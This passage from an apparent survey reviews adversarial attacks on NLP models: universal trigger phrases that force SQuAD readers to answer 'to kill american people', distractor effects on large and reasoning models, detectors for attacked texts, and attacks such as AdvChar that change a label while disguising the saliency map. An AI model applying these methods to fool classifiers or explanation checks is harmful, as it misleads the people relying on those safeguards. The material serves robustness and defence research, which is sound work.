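While AddSent writes a new sentence for each question, Wallace and colleagues applied their trigger search to SQuAD to find one piece of text that works for every question of a given type. For each type, they chose a wrong target answer in advance and searched for the words to put around it. The targets were "to kill american people" for "why" questions, "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". They counted an attack as successful only if the model selected exactly the target.

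The trigger for "why" questions was "why how; known because: to kill american people." Adding a shortened version to a passage about Tesla's daily walks changed the model's answer to "Why did he walk?" from "exercise" to the target answer, "to kill american people."

Wallace and colleagues made one set of triggers using a single BiDAF model and another using two BiDAF models trained from different random starts. They used the second set to test word order and position. The figures below are percentage success rates on BiDAF.

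| Test | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers from one model | 31.6 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |
| Triggers from two models | 31.6 | 34.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| Target answer alone | 0.6 | 13.8 | 28.6 | 16.9 |
| Question cut to its question word | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Different target answer | 44.5 | 40.8 | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| Shuffled words, average | 1.7 | 27.8 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Shuffled words, best of ten | 6.5 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
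| Trigger at the end of the passage | 37.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 31.6 |
| Words that often occur near real answers | 0.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 | 19.9 |

Cutting the question to "who?" made the attack succeed every time. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on answer type: "donald trump" is a person, so it fits. With the full question, the attack fails more often than it succeeds, so the other words must also guide the model. The 100% success rate could also come from word matching, because the triggers contain the question word, often more than once, so every word of the shortened question appears in the trigger. AddAny's results show how strongly BiDAF responds to such matches. Testing a trigger without "who" would help separate the two effects.

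Changing the target answer while keeping the surrounding words hardly weakened the attack. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" gave a success rate of 49.2%, and the "why" trigger worked better when its target was changed to "bomb in the classroom". That phrase isn't in the form of a reason, so the words before the target seem to matter more than the target itself.

The results for the targets alone support this reading for "why" questions, but less so for "when" questions. "January 2014" succeeded 28.6% of the time with no other words, whereas "to kill american people" almost never did. A date is easy to recognise on its own, but a reason probably needs a word such as "because". Nobody tried a target of the wrong type, such as a person's name in the "when" trigger, which would have tested the role of answer type more directly.

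Shuffling the words around the target answer made the "why" trigger almost entirely ineffective, and even the best of ten shuffles succeeded only 6.5% of the time. The success rates of the "who" and "where" triggers fell by less than a quarter on average. One likely reason is that shuffling usually moves "because" away from the answer, while a trigger that repeats "where" four times changes little when shuffled.

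Moving the trigger to the end of the passage raised the success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to 37.4%, a difference of only nine questions out of 155. The success rates of the other three triggers fell, two of them by more than half. The search had optimised them for the start, and moving a trigger also changes which words of the passage are next to it, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of position.

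Word statistics explain only part of the triggers' success. Wallace and colleagues counted the words that occur within four places of real answers and ranked them by pointwise mutual information with the question type. "Because" ranked first before "why" answers, but "how", which is in the "who" trigger, never occurred before a "who" answer. They then built twenty triggers for each question type from random selections of the ten top-ranked words, and even the best did little better than the target alone. The best "why" trigger had five other words between "because" and the target, and it never worked. This fits the shuffling result, since the ranking doesn't show how close to the answer the words have to be.

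Removing any single token from the trigger lowered the attack's success rate on BiDAF. On a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, however, removing some tokens raised it. The full "why" trigger succeeded 49.7% of the time on that version, while the shortened trigger "why how because to kill american people" succeeded 72.9% of the time. The removed tokens must have been suited specifically to the original model. Wallace and colleagues queried the ELMo model to decide which tokens to remove, so the 72.9% figure doesn't measure how well the attack works on a model the attacker has never queried.

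### What a map of one question would leave out

A saliency map of the Tesla passage might shade "because" darkly, identifying it as a word that matters. But the map shades each word only in its current position, so it could not show that "because" fails when it is five places further from the answer. It also could not show that the model would accept "bomb in the classroom" instead.

The "why" trigger also failed on about two-thirds of the passages when used with the full question. A researcher who mapped only one of the successes could not know this, so QADiver's reusable editing rules would be more useful here.

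Even so, the trigger tests show what BiDAF responds to but don't show how its layers turn "because" into a higher score for the next words. All the tests used models from before 2020.

### When larger models read the wrong passage

Transformers lose less accuracy to AddSent than older networks did, but the drop is still substantial. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested two sizes of ELECTRA. The larger, with 110 million parameters, gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.9% of those with a distractor. The smaller, with 14 million, fell from 78.2% to 54.0%. After retraining with AddSent examples, the larger model reached 88.4%. That figure may be too high, because AddSent has several versions of the same question, which may have appeared in both the training and test data.

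The closest recent counterpart to AddSent for large language models is a test in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, such as one about the minimum wage in California on a given date. One kind of misleading text gave the true figure for a different date, place or person. Another kind gave that same figure but falsely attached it to the date, place or person in the question. The test counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without any added text.

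| Text supplied | Chose the misleading answer |
|---|---|
| True but off-target | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but off-target, with the correct text | 0.9% |
| False, with the correct text | 21.0% |

AddSent corresponds to the third row, since its distractor describes something other than what the question asks about and the passage still contains the right answer. The weakness has nearly disappeared in that row. However, these models already knew the answers and read only one or two short statements, while a SQuAD model has to find its answer in a full paragraph. Wang and colleagues did not test larger proprietary models or models that reason before answering.

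False text is a different problem because a model can read it correctly and still give the wrong answer. Models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false text came first and 3.9% when the correct text did. The prompt put the question before both texts, so models may favour whichever text is closer to the question.

Models also sometimes chose the answer given in a text that they correctly judged, in a separate request, not to apply to the question. This happened in 20.3% of such cases when the model had no other text. One model, OLMo-2-13B, accounts for many of these errors.

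Systems that retrieve documents for a language model have the same problem on a larger scale. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) took medical exam questions that could be answered from the retrieved text and added distracting documents. Accuracy fell from 35.09% to 22.81% with conflicting documents and to 24.56% with adversarial ones. Earlier studies that *MUDDLE* (2026) reviews found that unrelated documents are often less harmful and that some can help.

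### Reasoning doesn't remove the weakness

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets. They added a random document, an unrelated chat, or a distractor written by another language model to resemble the question. The table shows scores on MultihopRAG, a dataset of questions that require combining several documents.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Question-like distractor |
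|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |

The model that did best without a distractor did worst with a question-like one, and DeepSeek-R1 had more trouble with the random document, so no single rule covers all three. Lee and colleagues report falls of up to 80% in a model's average score. That figure is misleading because they use the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to the lowest score, and the model fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one set of tool-use tasks.

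They also found that distractors more similar to the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. They suggest that the extra reasoning may have caused the errors, but hard questions could also lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. In *DAGGER* (2026), which adds irrelevant quantities to maths problems in Bangla, models trained to reason were less affected than standard ones, but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports a fall of about 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 after only two irrelevant details were added.

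The weakness is much smaller in some formal tasks. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a model has to combine a few rules and ignore the others. Most of the open models tested remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and some made no errors with 128. However, one reasoning model, deepseek-r1:14b, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules. An irrelevant rule in a logic puzzle may be easier to rule out than a sentence that shares the question's subject.

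These studies show that distracting text was still a serious problem for leading models of 2025, particularly when it was false or closely resembled the question. However, none of the studies ran AddSent itself on a large language model, and newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested.

### Influence without attention

In a test on simple arithmetic, Lee and colleagues found that one model attended more to the distractor when it answered wrongly. However, a study of smaller models shows how an attention map can fail to reveal the cause of an error.

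Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put irrelevant sentences before simple prompts to five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. With the prompt "The capital of Germany is", adding "Computers are useful." lowered the logit of "Berlin" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by 1.1, although the sentence offers no rival answer. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 drop from the false claim that the capital is Munich.

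The attention heads that normally find an answer in the context attended little to the irrelevant sentences. Kukreja and colleagues then intervened on all the heads in the middle layers. Blocking these heads from attending to the irrelevant text from the final position raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without the text recovered 41% to 90% of the drop in that logit. The text must therefore have affected these heads mostly indirectly, through what earlier layers had computed.

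An attention map of the answer-finding heads would barely shade the added sentence "Computers are useful." Leave-one-out importance, which measures how the output changes when text is removed, would show the effect of the whole sentence but not how it occurs. To find heads involved in the loss of accuracy, Kukreja and colleagues looked for those that attended to the irrelevant text and also contributed less to the correct answer when it was present. Blocking about ten of these heads per model from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four other tasks.

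## Finding the changed words when the original text is missing

Kukreja and colleagues could measure the effect of "Computers are useful." because they ran each model with and without the sentence. A website that screens comments for abuse has only the posted comment. A spell checker will flag "mooP" as a likely edit but not "I would recommend it to inadequate", and an attack that picks better synonyms can leave a sentence that looks ordinary.

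A defender without the original text may want to know whether anyone attacked the text (detection), which method they used (labelling) or which words they changed (localisation). Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. A detector can flag an attacked text without locating any of the edits, and a defender can spot a misspelling such as "mooP" without knowing whether it came from an attack or a typing error.

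### A million and a half attacked texts

Training a detector requires attacked texts. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,504,607 of them, produced by running twelve attacks against the transformer classifiers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The texts were film reviews and tweets about climate change, classified by sentiment, and tweets and online comments, classified for abuse. The collection includes only attacks that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. For abuse, the attacks targeted only toxic texts, because people are more likely to disguise an insult than to make a harmless remark look like one.

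One short review shows how differently the attacks work:

| Attack | Text | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the acting is amateurish | Negative | 63.7% |
| Pruthi | the acting is amateirish | Positive | 82.1% |
| DeepWordBug | the acting is aateurish | Positive | 91.2% |
| IGA | the acting is enthusiastic | Positive | 62.3% |

The classifier is right about the last text, since "enthusiastic" is praise. To measure how often attacks change the correct label, Asthana and colleagues had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 attacked texts from 1 to 5. The original label still applied to about 81% of the abuse texts, but only 48.3% to 52.4% of the sentiment texts, depending on the dataset. A positive review counted as changed if its median rating was exactly 3, so some of the texts counted as changed had only become unclear. Even so, a detector trained on this collection learns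 to recognise edited text, whether or not the edit fooled the classifier.

A display of one attack could show the problem with "enthusiastic", but not how common it is. The collection also shows that no attack is strongest on every dataset. TextFooler succeeded on 94% of SST sentences but only 51% of IMDB reviews, while VIPER, which replaces letters with accented lookalikes, succeeded on 63% of SST sentences and 88% of IMDB reviews. This may be partly because each attack could run the classifier at most 500 times per text, and TextFooler's initial ranking uses many of those runs on a long review.

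Changing more words didn't reliably make attacks more successful. DeepWordBug changed about 20% of the words on average and still produced more successful attacks than any other method.

### The traces each attack leaves

Xie, Brophy and colleagues used the same collection in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (undated) to test which traces reveal an attack. They started with BERT's representation of the whole text and added three groups of measurements.

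- **Surface features** include the number of non-English characters, words that mix capitals and small letters, and lowercase words after punctuation. These expose VIPER's accents and many misspellings.
- **Language-model features** measure how probable each token is in its context. An ill-fitting synonym gets a low probability even if its spelling is perfect.
- **Features of the attacked classifier** include its output probabilities, its gradients and its activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a label. An edit that looks harmless on the page can still produce unusual values here.

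The table shows how accurately an ensemble of decision trees detected attacks on RoBERTa. Half the texts were attacked, so guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | BERT only | + surface | + language model | + classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate tweets | 71.6% | 78.0% | 84.5% | 88.2% |
| IMDB | 76.6% | 91.5% | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| SST | 73.2% | 84.4% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 82.3% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
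| Hatebase tweets | 69.7% | 79.1% | 82.4% | 93.0% |
| Civil Comments | 73.3% | 75.4% | 79.0% | 84.4% |

Surface features made the biggest difference on film reviews. On the three abuse datasets, the classifier's reaction added more than surface features did, so a defender who can't see inside the classifier would lose a good deal of accuracy there.

Identifying which attack produced a text was harder. The system had to choose among eleven attacks and "clean", and its accuracy on texts aimed at RoBERTa ranged from 45.4% to 69.4%, compared with about 8% for guessing. It identified almost every VIPER text. On SST, however, it correctly identified only 9% of the texts from FasterGenetic, a genetic attack, and attributed 55% of them to TextFooler. Both attacks replace words with near-synonyms and differ mainly in their search method, which isn't recorded in the finished text.

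The system also often confused Alzantot's genetic attack with HotFlip, although the genetic attack evolves a population of altered texts while HotFlip uses gradients to choose its changes. Both implementations came from the same toolkit, OpenAttack. They may draw replacements from the same source, or the toolkit may leave marks such as changed spacing or capitals. If it does leave marks, some of the system's accuracy comes from recognising the toolkit, and an attacker could remove that clue by tidying the text.

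### Hiding words to see how far a text moves

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, look for instability in the classifier's representation of a text. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding $e$ for the whole text by averaging the classifier's final-layer representations of its tokens.
2. Rank the words by importance, in the main version by the norm of the input gradient.
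3. Replace each of the top 20 words in turn with a mask token, restoring it before masking the next, and compute the text's new embedding $\tilde e_k$.
4. Feed the importance scores and the resulting movements, in the order of the words, to a small recurrent network that classifies the text as attacked or clean.

The movement for word $k$ is the cosine distance between the two embeddings:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \tilde e_k}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert \tilde e_k \rVert}.$$

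In one example, an attack changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" moves the embedding by 0.028, compared with 0.012 for "severely" and 0.010 for "film". In the original sentence, masking "awful" moves the embedding by only 0.014. Without the original for comparison, a single value of 0.028 would mean little, so the network has to learn from many texts which patterns are suspicious.

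Tuck and Verma tested the method on IMDB, AG News and Yelp reviews, using successful attacks only. The attacked classifiers were RoBERTa and a related transformer, DeBERTa. The table shows their accuracies averaged over the six combinations of dataset and classifier. BERT-Attack, like A2T-MLM, uses a language model to propose replacements. The last column shows results for a rival detector that measures how steeply the loss can rise near the text.

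| Attack | Gradient ranking | Attention ranking | Random words | Rival detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 73% | 71% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 89% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 93% | 85% | 83% | 85% |

The main claim of more than 85% accuracy overstates the results for BERT-Attack. With the gradient ranking, five of the six BERT-Attack results were below 85%, and the lowest was 75.5%.

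Choosing words by gradient clearly works better than choosing them at random, but the random words did surprisingly well. Masking them moved the embeddings of attacked texts 1.88 times as far as those of clean ones, almost the same ratio as for words chosen by gradient (1.93). On IMDB reviews attacked with DeepWordBug, random masking gave about 93% accuracy. These results suggest that the whole text becomes unstable, including the unchanged words, though Tuck and Verma describe the changed words as unusually sensitive. Twenty random words from a short news item may include many of the changed ones, but that is less likely in a long film review.

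### What a detector learns from Shapley values

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, built a detector that examines how the classifier divides credit among the words. Each word's credit is its Shapley value, the average over possible orders used earlier for "bright" and "crafty", here with words added one at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier gives Positive a probability of 0.50 with no words, 0.20 for "terribly", 0.90 for "funny" and 0.80 for "terribly funny". The value of "terribly" is then

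$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.20 - 0.50) + (0.80 - 0.90)\big] = -0.20.$$

The same calculation gives "funny" a value of 0.50. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the final probability and the starting one. For full texts, Huber and colleagues approximated the values.

The detector receives a grid of numbers giving each word's credit for each label, but not the words. It learns how this credit tends to be spread in clean texts and in texts attacked with PWWS, a synonym-replacement method. The best versions reached F1 scores of 0.96 on IMDB, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST. In a two-dimensional plot of the AG News grids, clean texts formed four clusters, one per topic, and most attacked texts fell into a separate cluster.

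The detector may do well by flagging uncertain predictions, whichever words caused them. This would be a simpler explanation than Huber and colleagues' view that it picks up words with a suspiciously large influence. PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, so the classifier is probably only just confident enough to give many attacked texts their new label. The grid also contains this confidence, because a text's values add up to the prediction minus a fixed baseline.

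One of Huber and colleagues' results fits this account. On AG News, a detector limited to a linear rule scored 0.67, while more flexible ones scored at least 0.90. A linear rule can separate high totals from low ones but can't pick out those in the middle. They did not report a detector that uses only the confidence, which would have settled the question. The same doubt applies to Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, since ordinary texts on which the classifier is undecided might also have unstable embeddings.

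Both methods also depend to some extent on importance scores, so they might miss attacks that change the prediction but leave those scores nearly intact. The next section discusses such attacks.

### Pointing to the changed words

The gradient ranking in Guided Perturbation Sensitivity also produces a list of words that an attack may have changed. On Yelp reviews with one to six changed words, the 20 highest-ranked words included more than 80% of the changes. However, most of the 20 words are false positives. If an attack changed three words and all three are on the list, the other 17 were not changed.

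Tuck and Verma therefore also used a measure that gives a ranking a higher score when changed words are near the top. Ranking words by gradients scored higher than ranking them by attention or at random, with a score above 0.7 out of 1 for TextFooler on AG News. Better rankings went with better detection for BERT-Attack (rank correlation 0.66) and TextFooler (0.52), but not for DeepWordBug (−0.10), which misspells words and was the attack they detected best.

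*What Models Know About Their Attackers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods for locating changed words. The first uses BERT's representation of each token in context to classify the token as changed or unchanged. The second starts with a detector that uses the attacked classifier's activations for the whole text to predict whether the text was attacked. It then applies LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, to find the words that most support a prediction of "attacked". It sorts these words by score and ends the list where a score is no more than a tenth of the one before it.

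The token classifier reached an F1 of 0.74 and the LIME method 0.63, averaged over changed and unchanged words. Both did better than random guessing, which scored 0.53, but they still missed a lot.

The methods made different mistakes. In a review of the film *Ghost Ship*, an attack had changed "Vile and tacky" to "Hateful and dorky". The token classifier flagged all three words, including the unchanged "and", probably because BERT's representation of each word also reflects its neighbours. The LIME method did not flag "and", but in other texts it stopped too early and missed changed words. The token classifier also had trouble with some of VIPER's accents because BERT's software removes them before the text reaches the model, converting "îs" to "is".

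Xie and colleagues also tried to infer facts about the attacker, and could tell white-box from black-box attacks with 74% accuracy. But they list only HotFlip and TextBugger as white-box, so the system may have learned to recognise the style of those two attacks rather than any general sign that the attacker had access to the model.

### Unseen attacks and ordinary typing errors

A detector is of limited use if it recognises only the attacks in its training data. In the study of attack identification, Xie and colleagues left one attack at a time out of the training data, then tested the detector on it. The decision trees averaged 86% accuracy, with results ranging from 66.1% to 98.3%. The lowest was for VIPER on Civil Comments, although VIPER is the easiest attack to identify when it is in the training data. VIPER's accented letters are obvious to a reader, but the detector had no examples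 from which to learn that they indicate an attack.

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity gave similarly uneven results. A detector trained on TextFooler scored an F1 of 0.915 on DeepWordBug, slightly better than on TextFooler itself, but one trained on DeepWordBug scored only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. Flagging every text would have scored 0.67 if half the test texts were attacked. Training on misspellings evidently did almost nothing to help the detector catch fluent word replacements, so the claim that the method works on any attack needs qualifying.

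Changing the dataset can lower scores just as much. Huber and colleagues found that F1 fell to between 0.42 and 0.71 when they trained and tested on different sets of reviews. In the 2021 localisation study, the token classifier's score fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 on new datasets, but the LIME method's score fell to 0.28, apparently worse than guessing. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity held up better, scoring 0.878 on IMDB after training on Yelp and 0.855 on Yelp after training on IMDB.

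A detector should also ignore ordinary typing errors, but neither Tuck and Verma nor Huber and colleagues measured how often their detectors flag innocent misspellings. The closest evidence comes from tweets, which contain slang, odd spellings, user names and links. In the labelling experiments, the system labelled about a third of unaltered climate tweets with the name of an attack. It had to choose between eleven attack labels and one label for clean text, so a detector that only decides whether a text was altered should raise fewer false alarms. In one tweet that an attack had altered, both localisation methods performed poorly among the user names and links.

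False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, because about half the test texts were attacked. Suppose a website receives 10,000 comments, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will flag 90 attacks and 990 innocent comments, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct. A fair test would include comments with real typing errors, in realistic proportions, and report how many of them the detector wrongly flags.

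### A flag is not an explanation

A detector can correctly flag a change without explaining the classifier's error. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity can learn to flag a movement of 0.028 as suspicious without showing why the classifier treats "terrible" differently from "awful". When LIME highlights "Hateful", it explains the output of the detector, which is a separate model from the classifier that made the mistake. The detector may respond to "dorky" because the word is rare, while the classifier changed its label for another reason.

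A defender can test the flagged words by replacing them and running the classifier again. In the *Ghost Ship* review, replacing "dorky" with a common synonym would show whether the label depends on that word. If the label changes back, the defender has found an edit that matters without seeing the original text, but still doesn't know how the classifier's layers turned that edit into an error.

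## Whether explanations of attacks can be trusted

The classifier may not have relied on "dorky" in the *Ghost Ship* review, even though a map that shades the word looks right because film critics rarely use it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to make its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that researchers working on text often confuse the two.

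Suppose an SNLI model predicts a contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody", whatever the premise. The premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor, and the hypothesis is "nobody is outside". A faithful saliency map would shade only "nobody", though some readers would take this for a software error. A map that also shaded "woman", "street" and "outside" would satisfy most readers, because a person would compare all four words, but it would misdescribe the model.

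A trained network doesn't come with a list of its reasons, so researchers usually test a map by how well it predicts the effect of changing the text. One standard measure is Yeh and colleagues' infidelity:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is the list of importance scores, $I$ is a random change to the input and $f$ is the model's output. If the change removes two words with scores of 0.20 and 0.10, the map predicts a fall of 0.30. If the output falls by only 0.10, the squared error is 0.04. A faithful map has a low average error.

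### When the map and the attack use the same score

AllenNLP's attack and its plain-gradient saliency map both rank words by gradient norm, so their agreement on a word doesn't confirm that the word matters to the model. A changed label is evidence that it does, because the label comes from running the model on the edited text.

The same problem arises without gradients. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them, so a leave-one-out map will tend to highlight the words it edits.

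Tests of explanations can be circular too. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) warn that a test which changes one word at a time and compares the effects with a map's scores is close to an explanation method itself. A map may then do well on the test because it was made in a similar way. Infidelity is circular in a similar way because, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a least-squares calculation gives the scores with the lowest possible error once the tester has fixed the kind of random change. Those scores may do worse under another kind of change.

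### A new explanation for the same label

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) edited texts so that the explanation changed but the label didn't. Their black-box attack replaces words with near-synonyms, rejects any replacement that changes the label, and keeps those that move the importance scores furthest. They tested six kinds of model, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five datasets. The explanations came from plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights.

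In one AG News item about an air base in Romania, the attack changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", "location" to "places" and "romania" to "rumania". The classifier's confidence in the World label fell from 0.99 to 0.97. The correlation between the integrated-gradient scores before and after the attack was below 0.2, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

For every model, dataset and explanation method, the attack changed explanations more than random synonym replacement did. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of which word to replace, since the attack was only slightly weaker when it went through the words in random order but still picked the most disruptive synonym for each.

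Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not faithful, assuming that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. But a news classifier may well treat the names Rumsfeld and Clinton differently, since they refer to different people, and if it does, a faithful explanation has to change when one name replaces the other.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, make a related objection about image models. In one example, adding faint random noise to an image made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and slightly stronger noise raised the share to 85%. The copies would look similar to a person, but the network evidently processed them differently. Kiourti and colleagues argue that a fair test should compare explanations only for inputs that also receive nearly the same raw score for the predicted label.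 Otherwise, the test may measure the network's weakness instead of the explanation method's.

Their rule is stricter than requiring the same label, but a model can still reach the same score by relying on different words. The attacks on text show that a map of one sentence is a poor guide to a close paraphrase, but they don't show that either map is wrong about its own sentence.

### A new label with the same explanation

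In *AdvChar*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) did the reverse with an attack that changes the label but keeps the explanation similar, so that someone inspecting the map sees nothing unusual. The attack uses the displayed explanation to find influential words, swaps a few characters for lookalikes, and limits how much the words' importance ranking may change. They tested it on seven models, including BERT and GPT-2, with three explanation methods (plain-gradient saliency maps, LIME, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values). The table shows averages over the seven models.

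| Explanation method | Success on SST | Characters changed | Success on AG News | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 64.71% | 1.89 | 53.29% | 3.65 |
| Saliency map | 73.43% | 2.14 | 69.00% | 2.13 |
| LIME | 69.57% | 1.72 | 74.57% | 1.80 |

Abdukhamidov and colleagues used an overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare the maps before and after an attack. On SST with SHAP, the score ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 depending on the model. TextBugger, a character-level attack that ignores explanations, scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on SST.

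A map that looks similar before and after an attack may still be faithful. Suppose the attack alters one letter of "amateurish" and the label changes from Negative to Positive. The word may have caused both predictions, so a faithful method would shade it both times. The same shading misleads readers if they assume it means the word supported the same label. A map that also showed which label each word supported would make the model's error obvious, because it would show the altered "amateurish" supporting Positive.

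The disguise also works less well against an explanation method that the attack did not target. When the attack targeted LIME on SST, the overlap measured with SHAP was only 0.12 for BERT and GPT-2. When it targeted saliency maps, the overlap measured with LIME was still 0.62 for BERT, so the protection a second method gives depends on the method.

Converting lookalike characters to ordinary ones before classification also cut the attack success rate on SST, to 14% for BERT and 22% for GPT-2. Without this filter, the success rates averaged 75% and 68% across the three explanation methods.

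### What a masking test measures

The most common test of faithfulness masks the words that a map ranks highest and records what happens to the prediction. Crothers and colleagues masked words in that order, using integrated gradients, until the label changed. If the label of text $k$ changes after $C_k$ of its $N_k$ tokens, the model's score over $K$ texts is

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{C_k}{N_k}.$$

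The score is high when masking a few words is enough to change the text's label. A text whose label never changes gets the lowest possible score. Crothers and colleagues used models and texts from Asthana's collection of attacks. The table gives their results on unattacked texts, with fidelity as a percentage.

| Dataset | BERT fidelity | RoBERTa fidelity | BERT label never changed | RoBERTa label never changed |
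|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

On Wikipedia comments, the two models classify about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa is therefore usually right to keep its label, but this lowers its fidelity score.

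Masked texts also look unlike anything in the training data. SST sentences in the sample averaged about 12 tokens, and masking two moved the model's representation of a sentence well away from those of ordinary sentences. In one positive review, masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the model's confidence from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking two more words raised it to 94.8%, although the only word left was "words". Crothers and colleagues infer that the label often changes because the text no longer resembles the model's training data, and that the point at which this happens varies between models.

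Their third objection is that masking can itself be an attack. BERT classified an AG News item about a recall vote in Venezuela as World. Replacing "vote" with "election" changed the label to Business, and so did masking "vote". If the item's true topic stays the same, a model that changes its label easily is less robust, but it scores as more interpretable on the test.

Fidelity was higher on most attacked texts than on clean ones. For BERT on SST, it rose from 49.1 on clean sentences to 87.9 on those altered by TextFooler. Crothers and colleagues explain that attacks concentrate influence in a few changed words, which integrated gradients then rank near the top. If so, such maps could help people find the edits. But TextFooler stops once the label changes, so the labels of many attacked sentences may easily change back, whichever word is masked. Comparing the results with random masking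 would distinguish between the two explanations.

These objections apply mainly to comparisons between models. Crothers and colleagues accept masking tests for comparing several explanations of the same model.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, tried to repair the comparison between models. They studied comprehensiveness, the average fall in the model's output as one masks more and more words, starting with the highest-ranked. Two simple models show the problem. Each adds up four inputs, all equal to 1, with these weights:

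$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

Each model's weights explain it perfectly. Removing inputs one at a time, starting with the largest weight, lowers $f_1$ by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for $f_2$ is higher, at 0.90, only because $f_2$ depends mostly on one input.

Edin and colleagues therefore find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering could achieve for the given model and text, and rescale:

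$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Both perfect explanations then score 1. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one real model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first but rather poor for the second. The correction substantially changed some rankings of models. However, it still relies on masked texts, so it remains open to the objection that they are unlike anything in the model's training data.

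### Adversarial examples as a test

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, proposed using attacks to test explanations instead of masking words. An attacked text differs only slightly from the original but gets a different label. They argue that the model's reasoning must therefore have changed, and that a faithful explanation should change with it. They call a method's response to such changes its adversarial sensitivity. If $\tau$ is the correlation between the two rankings of words, the distance is

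$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2},$$

which is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Manna and Sett present a large distance as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Researchers testing explanation methods attacked BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by replacing words, misspelling them, or changing details such as names and numbers. They kept an attacked text only if the model assigned its new label at least 70% confidence. They avoided HotFlip and other gradient attacks, partly because some of the explanation methods also use gradients.

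The table gives their results for BERT. "Times input" means that the method multiplies each gradient by the embedding. The last three columns show average distances.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, SST | Word attack, SST | Names and numbers, SST | Word attack, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
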